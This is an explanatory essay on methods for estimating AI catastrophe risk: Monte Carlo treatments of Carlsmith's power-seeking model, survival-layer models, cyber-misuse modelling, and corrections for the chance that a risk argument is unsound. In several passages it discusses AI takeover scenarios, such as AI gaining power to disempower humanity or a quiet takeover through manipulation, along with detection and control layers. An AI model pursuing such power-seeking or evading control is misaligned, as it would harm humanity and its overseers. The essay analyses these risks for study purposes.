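In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Bates used Monte Carlo sampling to argue that people were overestimating the danger of AI escaping human control. The essay is now mainly of historical interest, but its headline figure of about 1.6% depended heavily on which average it used and how it treated correlation.

Bates took the structure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had split the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated it at about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. The steps include whether there will be strong incentives to build AI that can plan and pursue goals, whether that AI will be difficult to align, and whether it will gain enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Bates removed the deadline, excluded cases in which people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity, and asked 42 readers of online forums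 for their probability of each step.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each step in each simulation, the computer picked a respondent's answer at random, so a single forecast could combine the views of six people. About half of the simulated forecasts came out below 3%, and around 5% came out at 50% or higher. Many were low because one low answer pulls the whole product down and no high answer can make up for it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% gives 0.8%, while changing it to 100% gives only 8%.

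Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do. The geometric mean of the odds across the simulations gave a risk of 1.6%, while the plain mean was about 9.6%. Bates's conclusion can be true even if the overall risk isn't 1.6%. One reader illustrated the difference between the averages with a bet that pays out if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so a bettor should treat it as 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Bates replied that no single average could replace the full distribution, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean.

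Another reader objected to mixing answers from different people. Imagine an optimist who gives 10% for each of the six steps and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer picks between them afresh at every step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because almost every simulated forecast includes some of the optimist's answers. Bates responded by multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results:

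| | Geometric mean of the odds | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents had skipped questions, so the two rows aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, the same survey and six steps can support a headline figure of either 1.6% or 17.3%. Bates accepted that mixing might have cut the result by about half, but didn't consider this fatal when the estimates varied by orders of magnitude.

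All four figures also rely on Carlsmith's structure, which Bates held fixed while varying the parameters. A critic argued that a chain in which every step must go wrong will tend to give low answers, and that a model in which many things must go right for humanity to survive would give much higher ones. Bates agreed that the essay had treated the structure as fixed and said that examining it properly would take another essay. Bates also granted that the total risk of AI catastrophe was substantially above 1.6%, but suggested that a different structure might lower the estimated risk of the particular kind the essay covered, for instance if deliberate misuse turned out to be easier.

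Bates acknowledged that the model's structure assumes the chain runs only once, for a single advanced AI. If ten such systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.984¹⁰, or about 15%. No distribution over the six steps for a single AI accounts for the risk from multiple systems.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in 2023. One expert might give 15% for a quantity and another 80%, so the team added a second-order distribution for the variation in expert opinion, separate from the first-order uncertainty about what will happen. They also aimed to treat conflicting models as competing experts, and to include the general suspicion that abstract, many-step predictions tend to fail in unexpected ways. This addresses structural uncertainty more fully than Bates did, although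 a mistake that all the experts share still wouldn't show up in the spread of their opinions. Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop also found that one stage, in which AI causes $1 trillion of damage, fitted poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. Widening the distribution for that stage would not fix the mismatch.

### Simulating AI-assisted cyberattacks

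More recent work applies the method to harms that have some historical data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario they estimated

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

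The risk model splits an attack's chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and its baseline assumes that attackers get no real help from AI. Nine security experts estimated how the model's factors would change as AI became able to solve harder hacking tasks, but only for one scenario, which involved ransomware attacks on small businesses. A language model playing five different experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios.

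The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, which the researchers turned into distributions. For probabilities they used the Beta distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used a stretched version called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose an expert thinks there are most likely 200 attackers, but that there could be as few as 100 or as many as 2,000. The mean is 483, more than twice the best guess. A model that multiplied best guesses would leave out this difference for every factor.

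In each simulation run, Murray and colleagues drew all the factors from the same expert. If an expert was pessimistic about every factor, those estimates stayed together, which avoided the mixing of different experts' estimates that lowered Bates's mean. The total risk based on the human experts' estimates was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean.

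The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI's assumed abilities increased, while the spread in their probabilities stayed about the same. This may reflect real uncertainty about how very capable AI would affect attackers, or it may just be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Replacing the experts with the model would therefore have made the total risk look much smaller, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

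In the researchers' models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI has improved since then. To simplify the models, they assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every included step, with partial success counted as failure. Their simulated ranges don't include uncertainty about that assumption.

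Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art, even though the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Risk assessment works for nuclear plants because engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a plant can fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI because it operates in open-ended settings. *Bayesian networks*, which map how quantities depend on each other, can represent dependence between steps that simpler models ignore. But they become hard to compute as they grow, and they still need well-calibrated numbers as inputs. Jackson and colleagues also list open questions about how much of the range of possible risks a set of models should cover, how to use several models together, and how to check whether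 a model is good.

### Catastrophes missing from the list

A simulation includes only the routes to disaster that someone has written into it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of AI risk analysis. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events will miss the other two groups, a mistake they call the Lucretius problem.

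Their remedy is to have one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium. Such detail helps underwriters make an estimate, and it can also lower the estimate if the scenario turns out to need an implausible chain of events. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the teams independent and repeating the process, so that fewer and fewer events remain unimagined.

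Suppose the developer's scenario team describes a theft of the AI system, and underwriters put the yearly chance of a severe incident through such a theft at 1 in 5,000. Adding this to the original 1 in 10,000 triples the total to about 3 in 10,000. Adding it to the researcher's 10% would give at most 10.02%. Listing scenarios can't show how much risk remains in those nobody has thought of, so even a long list may still be incomplete.

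### Layers of protection

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways to survive, or layers of protection, instead of ways to fail. Extremely powerful AI may prove technically impossible, or humanity may ban it. If it arrives, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

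If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Lowering each chance from 90% to 80% raises the risk sixteenfold, to 1 in 625, whereas lowering each from 50% to 40% only about doubles it, to 13%. A very small risk calculated this way therefore needs very well-supported inputs.

In *What are the odds?*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Grossi (2025) accepts the formula but questions the 50% chance of detecting and disabling dangerous AI. Some of the most promising methods would use other AI systems, which would themselves have to be aligned. This layer matters only if alignment has already failed, so those methods would be unavailable. If they account for half of the layer's chance of working, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Splitting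 the methods equally into those that need aligned AI, those that need a ban on powerful AI, and those that need neither gives a risk of 10.4%. The equal splits are arbitrary, and Grossi acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance is controversial. But the objection holds for any split, because an analyst who uses an unconditional 50% ignores what the failure of the earlier layers implies.

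A protection that fails can also weaken later ones. In one of Grossi's examples, a ban cuts off funding for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, largely by improving itself. People then have only outdated methods for controlling it.

The list of layers may also be incomplete, and an omission makes the risk look too high. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives futures with many superintelligent AI systems as a survival story that the original model partly leaves out. Dung proposes combining survival models, as upper bounds on the risk, with step-by-step models of catastrophe, as lower bounds. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to listing the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, when it would be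 surprising if the real reason were not on the list. The comparison is weak support for a nearly complete list, because people have a lot of experience with parties and none with superintelligence. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities in each model are right, since overestimating one step could put a supposed lower bound above the true risk.

If a model includes a layer for unknown survival stories, its risk estimate depends on how many such stories the analyst assumes, and nobody has a way to count them. Grossi shows that giving this extra layer a 50% chance of working halves the risk to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%.

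### What a simulated range covers

With independent inputs, the developer's simulated risks run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Although wide, this range covers only the parameter uncertainty the developer entered. Narrow input distributions would have produced a narrow range, whether or not evidence justified those distributions. The range accounts for correlation between inputs only if the developer built it into the model.

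An analyst can make the range reflect some of the uncertainty about the model's structure by having the computer choose among several models at the start of each run. The researcher in the 10% case might give equal weight to a chain of steps with a mean of 2% and a survival model with a mean of 18%. The overall mean would still be 10%, but the range would now reflect the disagreement between the two models. It would still leave out any error that both models share and any route to catastrophe or survival that neither includes. To account for those, the analyst needs a separate term for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

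## Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed adding a term for the chance that the argument is wrong when estimating risks with low probabilities and very high stakes. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that a reader shouldn't simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The analysts can't fully allow for their own mistakes, and even an argument that looks flawless may have much more than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a mistake.

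Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

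A report supplies only P(X|A), so the reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be unsound and how large the risk is if it is. In their example, Ord and colleagues set both at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the risk, and the case where it is unsound adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Even when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, which sets P(X|A) to zero, P(X) can still be above zero.

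An argument is *unsound* if its theory, model or calculation is not adequate to support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, so P(X|not A) can be small.

### Which way doubt moves an estimate

In the 1-in-10,000 case, suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument is unsound, and a 1% yearly risk of a severe incident if it is. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595,

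or about 1 in 1,700. The second term contributes 84% of that. Even if the developer improved its system until the stated risk was zero, the total would still be 1 in 2,000, unless the improvements also made the argument more reliable or reduced the risk if it fails.

In the 10% case, suppose there is a 30% chance that the researcher's argument is unsound. AI may be much easier to control than the researcher thinks, so that the risk is, say, 1%. Including that possibility gives a total of 7.3%. Or the argument may leave out important routes to catastrophe, so that the risk is 30%, which gives a total of 16%. Treating the two errors as equally likely gives just under 12%. The chance of error here is six times the developer's, but including it changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, while the developer's estimate rose sixfold.

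Rearranging the formula explains the difference:

change in the estimate = P(not A) × (P(X|not A) − P(X|A)).

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what the risk would be if the argument were wrong. With a 5% doubt, the developer's figure can fall at most to 1 in 10,500, but it can rise as far as 5%. Very high estimates can fall much further than they can rise. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but has a 5% doubt about the argument and would put the odds at even if it were wrong, should lower their estimate to 96.6%. That more than triples the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe. A moderate estimate has room to move either way.

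Ord and colleagues expected their correction to matter little for moderate estimates, because an error term of 0.001 percentage points would double a risk of 0.001% but raise a risk of 10% to only 10.001%. Their expectation is reasonable when the chance that an argument is unsound is about one in a thousand. Arguments about superintelligence are harder to check, and doubts about them can raise or lower the estimated risk. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses, roughly, the possibility that objective moral truths exist and that a superintelligence discovers them, acts on them and spares humanity. He concludes that this possibility reduces the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, calls the estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021)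 a lower bound, because AI could seize power catastrophically even if some of his premises are false.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) applies the same reasoning to elections in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines a forecasting model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it also accounts for possible mistakes, such as a programming error or a staff member swapping the candidates' names when posting the result. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and the race is even without the model, the challenger's chance is about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in a billion.

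It is tempting to reply that a flawed model is as likely to be too high as too low. Alexander answers that the reader started at 50% and moved away from it only because of the model, so any weakness in the model should move the reader back. Lotteries are an exception. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and a mistake about how the organizers draw the winner is no more likely to favor Bob than anyone else. P(X|not A) is also one in a billion, so the correction is zero. The size of a number therefore doesn't show whether it needs correcting. What matters is whether someone needed a special argument to get it that low. (One commenter replied that Alexander might have misheard "million" as "billion". A one-in-a-thousand chance of that would double Bob's chance.)

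### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general background knowledge, such as Newton's laws. The *model* applies the theory to the case, for instance by specifying an asteroid's position and speed and deciding whether to include the pull of other planets. The *calculation* works out the answer. Theories and models only have to be adequate for the question, so Newton's laws will do for an asteroid but not for an electron in an atom. The argument is sound if all three parts hold up:

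P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

The probability that the model is right is conditional on the theory, because a bad theory tends to produce bad models, but the probability that the calculation is right is unconditional, because people make arithmetic mistakes whether or not their assumptions are good.

The usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty leaves out mistakes of arithmetic and failures of the background theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The theory he relied on was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate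 theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The developer's theory might be that an AI system behaves in use as it does in tests. The developer's model is that a harmful attempt occurs and then detection misses it, and the calculation is the code that produces the figure. If the developer gives the theory, model and calculation probabilities of 99%, 97% and 99% of being correct, the product is 95%, leaving the 5% doubt used above. In the 10% case the arithmetic is usually simple, so nearly all of the 30% doubt is about the theory and the model.

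For evidence on how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues turned to the records available in 2008:

| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Journals retracting biomedical papers | 0.006% of papers |
| The same, if all journals got the scrutiny that top ones do | 0.1% to 1% (modeled) |
| Hospital staff giving the wrong dose of a drug | about 1% to 2% of administrations |
| Flawed statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% of results |
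| Errors in real-world spreadsheets | around 88% |

From the hospital figures, they suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. They reason that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than nurses and doctors, and have more time, but are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude better.

None of these rates measures P(not A) directly. Most of the flawed statistics came from rounding and copying, and many such errors would not change a paper's conclusion. Retractions undercount serious errors because they miss the ones nobody noticed. Retracted papers had also passed peer review, which a company's internal safety analysis may not have. The modeled retraction rate of 0.1% to 1% is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the developer's doubt. Historical records of overconfidence are more relevant because they count wrong answers instead of flawed papers.

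### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and stars survive. A 1999 safety analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

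The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than the analysts had assumed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year. This is lower than the original bound, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

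The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the physics laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, changed more than once. Johnson (2017) describes the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether this radiation occurs. CERN then commissioned new work, which led to a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano.

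That paper combined three arguments. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they don't decay, cosmic rays should already have made dangerous ones, unless black holes can rapidly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they can't. Third, if both arguments fail, either the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one argument, because each later argument covers some cases in which the earlier ones fail.

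They still didn't think it was enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the second term of the formula would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for a value that low without a substantive argument.

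A reader commenting on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gave a good reason to put P(X|not A) low. The theory that predicts small black holes might form also predicts that they evaporate. If that theory is nonsense, there is little reason to expect black holes, so a failure of the safety argument would also undermine the case for the danger. Ord and colleagues' threshold calculation doesn't address this point. But the point doesn't establish a figure below 0.15%, and it depends on the theory failing as a whole, whereas black holes could form as predicted and then fail to evaporate.

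Johnson used the published error rates to argue that the ceiling on the LHC's risk comes mostly from the one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong. That ceiling assumes nothing about the risk if the assessment is wrong, so it is far above any sensible estimate. Johnson also pointed out that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. One physicist who worked on a safety report later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". According to Johnson, CERN also told its officials to describe the probability as zero instead of very small. A developer that assesses its own AI system has a similar conflict of interest, which is a reason to raise P(not A) however good the mathematics is.

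### Guessing at the second term

P(X|not A) is a guess, and critics can fairly object to that. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, but argue that even crude values are enough to change how one reads a very low figure. The table gives the developer's corrected risk for a range of guesses.

| Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if unsound: 0.1% | Risk if unsound: 1% | Risk if unsound: 10% |
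|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 50 |

Every entry is higher than 1 in 10,000, but the largest is more than 180 times the smallest. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that its published number is too low, but much less confident about the size of the error. Quoting "1 in 1,700" without the two guesses it depends on would repeat the original mistake.

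The formula is more useful for working backwards from an acceptable risk, as Ord and colleagues did with the LHC. If a regulator will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and everyone agrees that the developer's argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, the developer has to show that the risk is below 0.21% if the argument is wrong. It could try to show this with evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, such as the record of similar systems or a limit on how much the system can access. A developer that refuses to guess this risk can set it to 1, which gives an upper limit of about 5% on the total yearly risk.

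### Doubts about the doubt

The correction can seem never to end, since the estimate of P(not A) rests on an argument that could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues apply this to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that readers should take reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes

0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million = about one in ten million,

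still a hundred times the report's figure. By the same calculation, a developer who is 90% sure that the correction is misguided should move from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. Further rounds of doubt don't require an endless series of numbers, because a person can average over them, as Pearl did with the gambler's coin. But this reply only covers doubts that someone can put a number on. One of Alexander's commenters asked how to allow for the possibility that probability theory is the wrong method altogether, and the formula can't help there because it is part of that theory.

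A second, independent argument does more to reduce the doubt than further reflection on the first. Suppose the developer finds another argument that the risk is 1 in 10,000, also with a 5% chance of being unsound. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. Assuming the risk is still 1% in that case, the total risk falls from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 8,000. But if the second argument has a 50% chance of being unsound whenever the first is, the chance that both are unsound is 2.5%, and the total risk falls only to about 1 in 2,900. Two analyses are likely to fail together if they use the same test results or both assume that the system behaves in use as it does in tests.

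Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team assesses it. If the model predicts minor incidents as well as severe ones, the developer can check it against the minor ones, which happen more often.

### Alarm about anything

The correction might seem to forbid everything if no argument for safety is certain. Another commenter on Alexander's post mocked the LHC debate by arguing that running encryption software must count as an existential risk, because mathematicians may say that mathematics can't destroy the world, but some mathematicians are insane. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster and the two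 risks cancel out.

The reply depends on telling a real mechanism from an imaginary one. Johnson criticizes defenders of the LHC for confusing the two. One physicist told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some tiny probability. But the critics claimed that current theory allowed the collider to make black holes and that nobody had a good way to rule out the danger. A severe incident caused by an AI system is more like the black hole, because a developer can describe how one would happen and look for the early steps in testing.

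Philosophers call a related worry *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone claims such enormous stakes that even a tiny probability seems to be reason enough to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the 10% case, but the reply is weaker for the developer, whose published risk is small and whose corrected risk may be larger only because of a guess about the second term.

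### Counting the same doubt twice

The formula works only if the stated probability leaves out the chance that the argument is unsound, and stated probabilities often include it already. Suppose a researcher's argument gives a risk of 13.9%. The researcher allows a 30% chance that the argument is unsound, with a 1% risk in that case, and so publishes a figure of 10%. A reader who takes the 10% as the argument's own result and makes the same allowance again will get 7.3%.

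*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends distinguishing a person's credence "by my lights", based on their own reading of the evidence, from their credence "all things considered", which also allows for what other people think. The essay suggests publishing the first, because anyone who combines forecasts that already allow for other people's views will count those views more than once.

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, which gives his estimate before and after discounting it for the chance that his argument was wrong. He assigned probabilities to a list of claims that would defeat the case for AI doom, and combined them into a 30.6% chance of catastrophe. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by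 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried, which reduced it to 2.76%. Later that month he raised the initial estimate to 37.5%, and the same discounts produced 3.38%.

In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Robins that July, the podcaster Liron Shapira objected that Robins had picked three discounts out of many possible ones and treated them as independent. Robins called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor measures how much more likely some evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Humanity has survived so far whether or not a catastrophe is coming in 2027, so its survival hardly distinguishes the two. Bayes factors also multiply the odds, not the probability. Applied to the odds, the same three discounts would have turned 37.5% into 5.1%. Shapira also remarked that the final figure matched Robins's intuitive 3%, and Robins replied that his intuition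 had probably reflected the same considerations.

Multiplied together, the three multipliers equal 0.09. In Ord and colleagues' formula, applying them is equivalent to assuming a 91% chance that the argument is unsound and no risk of catastrophe if it is unsound. Even an argument that made catastrophe certain would therefore have given a probability of 9%.

In August 2026, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins called this method of discounting "completely wrong". His own argument now gave 42.22%. He dropped two of the discounts and gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median, a 0.88% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

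0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

This has the same form as the formula, with a 60% chance that his argument is unsound and the superforecasters' figure as the risk in that case. The old discounts would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%, so nearly all of the fivefold rise came from the change of method rather than from a year of news about AI. Robins describes the 60% as largely arbitrary. Using 80% would have given a risk of 9%, and using 40% would have given 26%.

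## How often stated uncertainties have been too small

Robins's 60% chance that his own argument was unsound and the 5% doubt about the developer's argument in the 1-in-10,000 case were both guesses. In some fields, scientists and engineers have published estimates with error margins for decades, and later results show how often those margins were too narrow. An analyst can use such a record to replace a guess with a measured allowance for error, provided the old estimates resemble the new one closely enough.

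### Error bars in science

Scientists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, or sigma, which should equal the standard deviation of the possible errors. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the true value lies within 1.96 sigma of the measurement 95% of the time, and within 3 sigma 99.7% of the time.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012; first published in 1986) compared older values of fundamental constants with later, much more accurate ones and found that physicists had been overconfident. For instance, the electron mass recommended in 1961 was 3.3 sigma away from the 1990 value.

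In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared 340 old measurements from particle and nuclear physics with newer ones at least four times as precise. About 5% of the old values were wrong by more than 4 sigma, roughly 700 times the share a normal curve predicts. The share would have been even higher if Shlyakhter had not excluded errors above 10 sigma as major mistakes.

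Forecasts of national populations and US energy use did even worse. Energy forecasts for 1990 had smaller errors when made in 1987 than in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the true values fell far outside them about as often. This comparison is weakened by the fact that the forecasters gave low and high figures without saying how likely the true value was to fall between them. Shlyakhter treated each range as a 68% interval, and assuming a higher percentage would have made the forecasters look more overconfident.

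The largest study of this kind, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined sigma. The table shows how often the two measurements disagreed by more than a given number of sigmas.

| | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
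| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically never |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

These distributions have *heavy tails*: extreme errors are much more common than on a normal curve. A disagreement of three sigma or more should happen by chance once in 370 comparisons, but it happened about once in 14 in medicine and about once in four between laboratories. In Bailey's data, disagreements of more than 10 sigma were only about three to seven times rarer than those of more than 5, whereas on a normal curve they would be tens of quadrillions of times rarer.

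Suppose the developer got 1 in 10,000 from a measurement that put the system 3.7 sigma below some danger level, by assuming that errors follow a normal curve. If they instead follow a heavy-tailed curve close to the one Bailey fitted to nuclear physics, the chance that the true value is above that level is about 1 in 30. A 10% figure from the same kind of calculation would correspond to a gap of 1.3 sigma, and the heavier tail would raise it only to 16%.

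Bailey found that scientists judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, but that large errors come from causes nobody has included. Enlarging every error bar therefore wouldn't fix the problem. At one particle collider, the unsuspected cause was current leaking from a nearby electric railway. A German laboratory took eight years to trace a 50-sigma discrepancy in its measurement of gravity to a plausible but false assumption about one device. Publication bias can't explain how often large errors occur, because producing one false five-sigma result from normally distributed errors would mean discarding millions of studies.

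Six leading national laboratories had much lighter tails when they compared physical standards such as length and mass. Their record would change the developer's 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. But the same laboratories had heavy tails in chemical analysis, so a good reputation doesn't guarantee accurate error bars. All these rates may also be too low, since measurements that share a method can agree and still be wrong.

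Bailey's figures give some support to the 5% doubt about the developer's argument. In almost every disagreement above 5 sigma, at least one team missed something important. If one team in each such pair was at fault, between 1% and 6% of measurements had a serious unsuspected error. A company's safety analysis of a new technology is unlikely to be more reliable than these measurements were.

### Reactor accidents

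Engineers who estimate the risk of a rare disaster usually have to wait decades before they can compare the estimate with what happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first detailed probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, when US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. The analysts gave their accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, which for core melts would mean a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

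In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. The analysts had too little data, had used some faulty statistics, and could not quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. On the other hand, the analysts had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident.

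The nuclear industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study's mean risk was too high by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, argued from operating experience that the study's median could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Parry (1981), in *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, objected that Lellouche's argument treated all plants as identical, and that assuming there would be no core melts until 2000 could not test the estimate. Lellouche conceded that the plants probably differed, and reported that newer calculations had raised the factor from about four to about nine. Both men counted no core melts so far, although later analysts count the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as one.

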